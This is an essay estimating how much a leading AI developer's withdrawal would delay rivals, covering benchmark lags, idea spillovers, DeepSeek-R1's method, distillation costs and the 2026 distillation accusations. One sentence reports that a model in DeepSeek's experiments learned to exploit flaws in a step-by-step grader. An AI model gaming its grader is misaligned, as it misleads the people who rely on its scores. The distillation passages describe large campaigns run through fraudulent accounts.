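Developers took longer to match earlier leading models than the 103 days Google needed to match GPT-5. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and other developers took one to two years to produce language models of similar size and ability. Meta's OPT-175B, which it shared openly with researchers, came out in May 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first models that most users regarded as its equals, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, reached the public in February and March 2024.

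The gap between the leading companies has clearly shrunk, but the trend is less clear for the followers. Britain's estimates of how far open models lag in hacking have fallen, while Epoch AI's estimates of their general lag have risen from three months to four. Epoch AI's essay describes the open-model lag as roughly constant and tentatively attributes this to Chinese and open-model companies keeping about the same disadvantage in compute. It also expresses doubt that the American lead over China will narrow much in the next two or three years.

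The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. According to scaling01, the length of software engineering tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer four months behind the leader can handle tasks only half as long.

### Why a lag is not yet a delay

The first difficulty is that nearly all lags are measured from public release, while delay also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. From Anthropic's limited figures, scaling01 estimates that the model would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, higher than anything in the table. The public first got access to a model of about that level on June 9, when Fable 5 came out. Judged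 by public releases, Anthropic was behind OpenAI throughout the spring, but by this estimate it was probably ahead.

Anthropic set none of the table's records before June 2026, so going by the table alone, its withdrawal in August 2025 would not have delayed the public frontier before that month. Including Mythos Preview changes the answer, because no public model from another company had reached 161 two months after Anthropic's staff began using it. The length of the implied delay is uncertain, since OpenAI and Google also have internal models and the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. Anthropic's lead also depends on the task. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 80 percent on PortBench and GPT-5.5, released in April, 78 percent. On the browser flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.

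Companies hold back their models for different lengths of time, so the lag between public releases can differ from the actual lag between developers. Google's tenth place in September and first place in October must partly reflect what it had chosen, or been able, to release. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American companies might hide another month of their lead over Chinese ones.

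Followers can also raise their benchmark scores, without cheating, by working hardest on what the benchmarks measure. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as models two months old, but CAISI's showed it to be eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks are not public. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested advanced mathematics. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, put it behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. If a follower is further behind than its scores suggest, an estimate based on those scores will understate the delay from a withdrawal.

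China's lag is also subject to a selection effect, because it is always measured from whichever Chinese company is doing best at the time. That was DeepSeek in April, Z.ai in June and Moonshot in July. This is the right company to use when estimating the effect of a withdrawal, because only the first developer to reach the leader's level matters. But nobody knows in advance which company that will be, or whether its luck will last. In July, scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index already put Google behind the Chinese developers, three months before Google took first place.

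Averages of past lags also omit any capability that no follower has matched yet. When Kimi K3 came out, the gap reported in headlines was about five months, but it covered only capabilities that Chinese developers had already matched. They had not matched Mythos Preview, which was already more than three months old, and scaling01 expected them to take until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. If Moonshot and Z.ai each kept up their own faster recent pace, the lag would be closer to nine months.

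The last difficulty is that followers' progress depends partly on the leader. Epoch AI's essay lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: find better methods itself, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). The last two work only while another company is ahead. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (November 2026) reported that new blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with American limits on the use of overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese flagships such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Limited access to chips may by itself account for much of the delay. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six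 months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader stops, and takes those three months to match the leader's last model. If it then progresses at the leader's old speed, it takes 15 months in total to reach the capability the leader would have reached in a year, so the delay equals the three-month lag. If it progresses at only 80 percent of that speed once it has nobody to follow, the remaining year of progress takes 15 months. It then arrives after 18 months, and the delay is six months, twice the lag. The 80 percent figure is invented for this example. The true figure may be close to 100 percent for an American rival that can still learn from another leading developer.

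## How research ideas pass from one developer to another

How much a leading developer's withdrawal would slow its rivals depends partly on how many of their ideas came from it. Rivals get ideas from papers, technical reports and conversation, by studying the leader's products, and simply by learning that something works. When a company makes progress in these ways without paying the full cost of the original research, economists call that progress a spillover.

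### Papers, conversation and products

A research paper usually passes on the most detail, because it gives readers the method, the settings and results to check their own version against. Companies' technical reports on their models range from near-complete recipes to little more than test scores. The citation analysis *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* estimated the typical lag between American firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Both figures are far too long for AI, where researchers often read a rival's paper within days, but even in AI, published science probably spreads faster than technology.

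Ideas that nobody publishes can still spread through conversation. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel describes interviews with managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors, and the eleventh was included only because others had named it as an exception. An engineer would help a rival if the information was useful but not vital to the engineer's own firm, and if the rival seemed likely to return the favour. One firm kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. It lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

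If AI researchers behave like steel engineers, they trade small improvements fairly freely, while each company guards its few most valuable methods. A company that gave up capabilities research would soon have little to trade, so its staff would probably hear less from their friends at other companies. That would make it harder for the company to catch up after a pause.

Rivals can also learn from a product without seeing inside it. Smaller models run faster, and Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. Prices can also suggest a model's size, since larger models cost more to run. OpenAI hid the reasoning of one model it sold but still charged customers for the hidden text, so they could tell how much the model had written before answering.

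### The news that something works

A company deciding whether to pursue a research idea has to guess whether it will work. Suppose success would be worth five times the cost of trying. If the company gives the idea a one-in-ten chance, the expected gain is half the cost, and it will spend its money elsewhere. If a rival's success then raises the chance to seven in ten, the expected gain is three and a half times the cost. Even if the rival hasn't revealed any details of its method, the company has learned the most valuable fact about it, which is that it works.

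News that another developer has succeeded also changes how researchers interpret failure. Three failed attempts would otherwise suggest that the idea is wrong, but a team that knows the idea works will suspect a mistake in its own attempts and keep looking for it.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later. Landy had already run the mile in about 4:02 several times, so he might well have broken four minutes that summer without Bannister. A quick second success can mean that the first one inspired it, or that both runners were already close to it.

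Epoch AI's clearest example of the effect is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked and knew the general design of its network, but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. Their version, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 on proteins from the 2020 prediction contest, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used roughly half the compute. DeepMind didn't publish the full details until the day the team published RoseTTAFold.

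### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case in language models began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Before answering, such a model writes out a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with about 12 percent for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

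The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Its graphs showed o1's accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer, so rivals could infer that a larger investment would probably produce a better model. OpenAI printed a few chains of thought as examples but decided not to show users the raw chains, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. It did not publish the training algorithm, data, rewards or model size.

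DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days later. R1 scored 80 percent on the same AIME problems and somewhat below o1 on graduate-level science questions. By then OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, so DeepSeek had matched the September frontier rather than the current one. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published the model's weights and its method. A later revision of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), added details including the cost of training.

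DeepSeek's method is simple enough to describe in full. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and software checks each one against the known solution. Each answer *i* gets a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so it has to succeed occasionally from the start. After 10,400 rounds of this, an experimental version called R1-Zero had improved from 16 to 78 percent on the AIME. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but during training its answers grew longer and it began to check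 and revise its own work.

The table compares what OpenAI's announcement offered a rival with what DeepSeek ended up doing.

| Question | OpenAI's announcement | DeepSeek's solution |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of training? | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | The same, with an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in early 2024 |
| What should training reward? | No answer | Correct final answers in a set format |
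| Should a second model grade each step? | No answer | No, after trying it |
| Should the model search through possible steps, as game-playing programs do? | No answer | No, after trying it |
| How large must the model be? | No answer | 671 billion parameters for R1, after early trials with 7 and 16 billion had failed |
| Does more compute help? | Yes, both in training and in answering | Yes |

The failed attempts were probably a large part of the work. Grading each step of a model's reasoning was a respectable idea, and Hunter Lightman, who was later on the o1 team, was among those who had published on it. But DeepSeek found that steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and that the model learned to exploit flaws in the grader. OpenAI's earlier publications may therefore have led its rivals in a less useful direction for a while.

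According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the final reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days. This training and the preparation of some training data cost about $294,000 at rental prices, excluding the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, and the preliminary experiments. With a strong base model and a working recipe, another company could have repeated the last stage in a few weeks. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which is at least possible given these figures. An idea that changes pretraining would spread more slowly, because a company can use it only in a new pretraining run.

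R1 reflects more than the spread of ideas, however. DeepSeek says that the web pages it collected to pretrain V3, the model R1 was built on, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add OpenAI's outputs deliberately.

### Whether the idea was already common

How long reasoning models would have taken without OpenAI depends on whether other groups were already pursuing the idea or needed to see a public success before investing in it. We can't determine this just from how quickly DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1.

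There is good evidence that the idea behind o1 was common. The programmer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described o1 as an extension of asking a model to "think step by step", a trick researchers published in May 2022. *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital, called the combination of language models with the reinforcement learning used in game-playing programs a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Starting in 2022, several groups had also trained models on the models' own successful chains of thought. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024 and Google released one in December, which would have been hard without earlier work.

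The case that o1 mattered as a demonstration is that other developers had the idea but had not invested enough in it. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that few studies had focused on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Many researchers had tried small versions, but no other company had released anything like o1. If everybody wanted such a model and knew roughly which methods to try, something must have kept them from committing enough people and chips. A plausible explanation is doubt about whether it would work.

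DeepSeek's failures with small models fit either account. If the method works only on large, capable models, several companies would have discovered this at about the same time, when their models became good enough. But a company that saw the method fail on small models might have given up if OpenAI hadn't just shown that it could succeed. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it persisted after those failures.

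The date of one experiment could help settle how much R1 owed to o1. DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The result scored 22 percent on the AIME, compared with 8 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. The paper's wording could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch on September 12, or only that Alibaba released the base model before then. If the experiment came before the launch, DeepSeek was already working toward R1, and o1 can at most have sped up that work.

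The two accounts imply very different delays. Suppose OpenAI had withdrawn before o1 and DeepSeek had been the next to build a reasoning model. If DeepSeek would have finished R1 in January 2025 anyway, the delay would have been about four months. If o1 led DeepSeek to start a year earlier than it otherwise would have, the delay would have been 16 months. Google or Anthropic would probably have built one before DeepSeek, which would shorten both delays. The number of groups already working on related methods makes a delay of several months more likely than one of several years, although this can't be tested.

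### Leaks and imitation in older industries

Economists have measured how quickly companies in other industries learn about and copy each other's inventions. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the new product or process worked within about a year.

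A company that knows how a rival's product works still needs time and money to make its own version. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared the innovator's costs, from applied research to the product's launch, with those of a legal imitator. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers relied on the innovating firms' estimates. Imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation on average and took about 70 percent as long, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

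Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical experience that no patent disclosed. Patents did little to prevent imitation. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11 percent.

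Imitation has also become faster. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long competitors took to appear after the first sale of each of 46 major product innovations. That time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the drop to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to growing markets.

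The lags of weeks or months between AI companies continue this trend. However, Mansfield's 65 percent includes what a chemical company spends to build a plant and find customers for the product it copies. An AI company may already have the chips, the customers and most of the software, so a new training method could cost much less to copy than to invent. But AI companies also have plenty of the undocumented experience that made one product in seven so expensive to imitate.

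### Secrecy since 2023

The leading companies used to publish much more. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size and the sources of its training data. Its report on GPT-4 in March 2023 omitted the size, data, compute and training method, citing competition and safety as the reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

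This kind of secrecy mainly stops ideas from spreading through papers. A company that wants customers still has to show what its model can do, which also shows rivals what is possible. It can avoid this only by keeping the model secret, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks, when rivals had at most rumours to go on. Other companies can also publish what a leader conceals. OpenAI kept its method for building reasoning models private, but within about four months DeepSeek had published one that worked about as well.

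The value of the remaining secrets is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks compute separates companies more than methods do, and doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. It notes that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy finished methods from rivals. The leaders also copy ideas from smaller companies, whose publications they read. As a rough guide to the size of spillovers in general, Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent.

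The leading American developers usually match each other's benchmark scores within a few months, so none of them seems to have a secret that gives it a lasting advantage. But they could have different secrets of about the same value. In that case, each company's withdrawal would deprive the field of something the others lack, even though they had been matching its scores.

### Which ideas a withdrawal would remove

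When a developer withdraws, its rivals keep what they have already learned. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, every other developer would still know how to train a reasoning model. They would also know what OpenAI's latest models could do, and could spend months working out how to do the same. Losing OpenAI's new ideas would therefore hardly slow them at first.

Most of the methods that the company had found but not shared would stay inside it if it paused and kept its staff. If it shut down, its researchers would take at least some of those methods to new employers. It could also publish everything when it stopped, which would shorten the delay and partly defeat the purpose of stopping.

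If the leading company withdraws, the ideas it would have had next are lost until somebody else has them. Mansfield's figures allow a rough guess at how much this would slow a rival. Suppose the rival takes a fraction *q* of its new methods from the leader, and copying a method costs 65 percent as much as inventing it. Without the leader, the rival has to invent those methods itself on the same budget, so its progress falls to 1 − 0.35*q* of the old rate. If it took a third of its methods from the leader, it slows by about 12 percent, and a capability that was a year away arrives about seven weeks late. If copying costs only 20 percent as much as inventing, which may be closer to the truth for software, the same rival slows by 27 percent and the capability arrives more than four months late.

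Nobody has measured *q* for an AI company, and a third is probably too high an estimate of how much one American leader depends on another. The calculation also assumes that the rival must replace every missing idea by itself. The remaining leader and the developers that publish their work would supply some of those ideas, which would shorten the delay. The delay would be longer if the missing idea were one, like o1, that others would not have funded until they had seen it work.

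## Training a follower on the leader's outputs

A developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. In this method, called distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies training material for a weaker one (the student). Distillation is cheap and effective, so a follower's progress may depend on having a leader to learn from.

### How it works

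The developer first chooses prompts, usually in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming or mathematics. It sends them to the teacher and collects the answers, including the working if the teacher shows it. It checks the answers, for example by running the code or comparing the final number, and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Finally, it usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new problems. Having trained on the teacher's answers, the student succeeds often enough to learn from these attempts.

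*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data and to grade their own model's attempts.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress a large network into a small one that was cheaper to run. Since they owned both, they could see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. The teacher computes a score zᵢ for each answer *i* and converts the scores into probabilities:

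pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability spreads over the answers. If qᵢ is the student's probability for the same answer at the same temperature, training minimises

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

usually together with a second term that rewards the true answer. The factor T² keeps the two terms in proportion when T changes. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, including those for wrong answers, which show the student what resembles what. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training but only 74 after distillation from a large network that made 67. Another student never saw a 3 during distillation, yet it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test once the researchers had corrected a single setting.

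A company that buys access to a rival's model normally gets only text. It then has to treat each token that the teacher wrote as the right answer, and it minimises

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token number *t*. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "Canberra" 90 percent of the time and "Sydney" 10 percent. A student that sees the probabilities learns both figures from one example, whereas a student that sees only text needs many samples to learn the ratio. Averaged over enough samples, the two losses are the same at T = 1, so the lack of probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Hiding the teacher's chain of thought is probably a greater obstacle, because the student then sees the result without the work.

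### What a set of answers costs

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens, or 8,000 tokens each. Suppose a follower bought a set of that size from a rival at $25 per million tokens, a price chosen for illustration:

800,000 samples × 8,000 tokens = 6.4 billion tokens

6,400 million tokens × $25 per million = $160,000

If the follower kept only one answer in four, it would pay $640,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on two passes through the finished set would take roughly 1,700 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or a few thousand dollars in rent. The total is less than a million dollars, while CNAS estimates that a large training run costs hundreds of millions. However, the follower still has to pay for the pretrained model it starts from, and this kind of distillation does little to reduce that cost.

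### How much it helps

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train several small open-weight models, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives their scores on the AIME competition, on which R1 scored 80 percent.

| Model | Training | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 29% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 56% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distilled from R1 | 70% |
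| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 73% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Large-scale reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both models started from the same base. The model trained on the teacher's outputs scored 26 points higher than the one that learned without a teacher, whose training was long and much more expensive. But no student reached the teacher's score, and DeepSeek concluded that further progress would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

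A very small set of the leader's answers can substantially improve a follower's model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. Its AIME score rose from 27 to 50 percent after 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. Training on all 59,000 problems they had collected raised the score only to 53 percent. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen model presumably had most of the knowledge already and learned how to use it. A follower with a weak base model would gain less.

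Busbridge and colleagues, in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), compared distillation with ordinary pretraining at many sizes. Distillation was the better use of compute only up to a point, beyond which a model with enough data did as well without a teacher. If the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary pretraining was the better choice. A follower avoids that extra training because the leader has already trained the teacher.

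Some skills transfer better than others. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling airline and retail customers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to Claude, the model's score for which tool calls depended on which others rose by 0.27, to 0.99. Its score for the order of the calls rose by only 0.08.

These results show why distillation by itself rarely takes a follower past its teacher. One exception is when the developer trains the student only on the teacher's correct answers. If the teacher solves a problem 30 percent of the time, 16 answers will almost certainly include a correct one, and the student may end up more reliable than the teacher. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers. But if no teacher ever solves a problem, the training set will contain no correct answers to it, and the follower will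 have to learn to solve it through its own research.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made the year's first major accusation on February 12, in a memo to a US House committee. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

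Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign through 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests covered |
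|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

These are Anthropic's own counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, another Washington think tank, warns that nobody outside the company has verified them.

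The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the first three campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". A third would be only 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek's share was much smaller than that. If exchanges averaged the same length in all three campaigns, MiniMax collected at least 120 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, which is less than R1's set. If Anthropic caught most of DeepSeek's activity, Claude's answers were at most a modest part of DeepSeek's training data.

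In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions, Lawfare reported. Moonshot had allegedly distilled Claude Fable 5, among other models, for Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes outside experts who objected that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. It also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time he counted between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. But Fable 5 first went on sale on June 9, so the gap was about five weeks. That is too short to pretrain a new model on Fable 5's answers but long enough for some post-training.

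The broadest accusation came on September 8 in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six developers, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four Anthropic had named, and calls distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how much the models gained. They also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

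China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), which covered the June accusation. In that article, a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

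Some Western critics also dislike the charge. Vitalik Buterin writes that he sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. Lambert makes a similar objection in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, noting that distillation is standard practice and that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert thinks the real offence is abusing access to the models, and would call it that. He and Buterin may well be right about the vocabulary, but a follower gains just as much from a teacher's answers whether or not it was entitled to them.

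### What followers lose when a leader stops

If Anthropic stopped advancing the frontier but kept selling Claude, followers could keep training on its last model's outputs until they matched it. They would lose only the outputs of the better models Anthropic would have built next. A shutdown would also end their access to the current model, but they would keep the outputs they had already collected. Everyone else could still distill the followers' open-weight models. According to Lambert, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

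If Anthropic withdrew, followers would lose little as long as OpenAI and Google kept selling access to their models. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting Claude's outputs, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Switching to another company's model should not be much harder, since the American agencies say Moonshot trained on outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A follower would lose the difference in quality between the best model and the second best, which might be noticeable in a field such as coding if Claude were well ahead there.

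The frontier would be affected even less. The next developer to reach it would probably be OpenAI or Google, and none of the 2026 accusations concerns either of them. Distillation is therefore a poor reason to expect one American company's withdrawal to cause a long delay.

It matters far more if all the leaders stop together. Suppose they do, but keep selling their last models, and the best follower is six months behind. If its progress slows by a fraction *d* once it has matched those models and has no teacher left, a capability that the leaders would have reached a year after stopping arrives late by

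delay = 6 + 12 × d/(1 − d) months

The delay is nine months if *d* is 20 percent and a year and a half if *d* is 50 percent. Critics of the White House noticed that its accusation implied a large *d*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* argued that, if the charge was true, Moonshot needed American models to exist before it could build K3.

The slowdown might not last. The investor Kevin Xu, cited by Lambert, thinks that companies that depend on distillation never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. Cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but could make them stronger competitors later. If he is right, *d* would start high and shrink as the followers built up their own research, so the formula would overstate the delay to distant capabilities.

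### The share that nobody has measured

*America First*, an essay on Substack, proposes measuring what proportion of any release by a developer outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the proportion is high, the essay argues, the United States could slow AI worldwide by itself, without a treaty. American officials who say that China depends on American models and that China would overtake America if America paused need to explain how both can be true. The essay's evidence is, by its own account, mostly "a few interesting tweets".

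The direct way to measure distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because the base model and the rest of the training data belong to the Chinese developer, the records of what it collected are scattered among American companies, and the two runs would be very expensive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector either.

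Indirect evidence of distillation is ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This could be because those skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies worked harder on what customers pay for. Resemblance between models is also an unreliable sign. *When Agents Look the Same* found that training a student model on Claude's records made its replies more like Claude's, by 1.36 points on the researchers' scale, but also more like those of DeepSeek's R1, by 0.81 points, though none of the training data came from R1. It is also often unclear what should count as derived. Lambert gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model to train a small document reader, uses the reader to prepare a large body of text, and trains a new model on that text.

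Even knowing the exact share of a follower's training data that comes from the leader would not be enough to determine how much the follower would slow down without it. A company might take 40 percent of its fine-tuning data from Claude because that was the cheapest source, and replace it within weeks by paying programmers or using its own model. Another might take only 2 percent, but use it to teach its model a skill it could not teach any other way. A better test would be to observe what happens when the supply stops. This autumn's blocks on distillation came close to that, but limits on overseas data centres hit the same companies at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two delayed their releases.

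## Where the researchers go when a developer stops

Researchers know many things that their company's papers, products and outputs don't reveal, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. If a leading developer stops, its researchers may take this knowledge to a rival, found a company, do other work for the same employer or leave the field. The length of the delay depends partly on how many do each and how productive they are afterwards.

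### Four destinations

A researcher who joins an existing rival can resume similar work within weeks and may bring some of the leading developer's unpublished methods. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, although departing employees still cannot legally take trade secrets.

Researchers who start a company must first raise money, hire staff and get chips, so they contribute little to the frontier for a year or more. But the field may end up with an extra competitor.

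If staff move to safety or product work inside the same company, as Irving proposed, they can return to capabilities research as soon as the company resumes it. Some safety work also makes models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them on safety teams, developed a way to train AI systems on human judgements, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

The frontier loses most when people leave the field, although they too can come back.

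### Founding a competitor

Dario Amodei, who had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year with six former colleagues. They took with them the belief, still unusual at the time, that models would keep improving with more computation and data. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled measuring this trend when a model cost only $1,000 or $10,000 to train. The group forecast that it would hold for models costing up to $10 billion.

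Anthropic released its first Claude model on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. It matched GPT-4 a year later, more than three years after Amodei left OpenAI. The company started with fairly little money. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that it raised $124 million in May 2021 and that investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026.

It is hard to tell whether the departures slowed OpenAI. GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came out nearly three years after GPT-3. However, GPT-4 needed far more compute, and OpenAI also built ChatGPT in the meantime. If the departures did hold back the frontier in 2021 and 2022, Anthropic has probably more than made up for it since, as it is now one of the three leading developers.

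New companies can also lose founders to established ones. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI. The company raised $2 billion that July. Its first product, released in October, was a service for fine-tuning open-weight models rather than a frontier model. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta the same month. In January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI little more than a year after leaving it.

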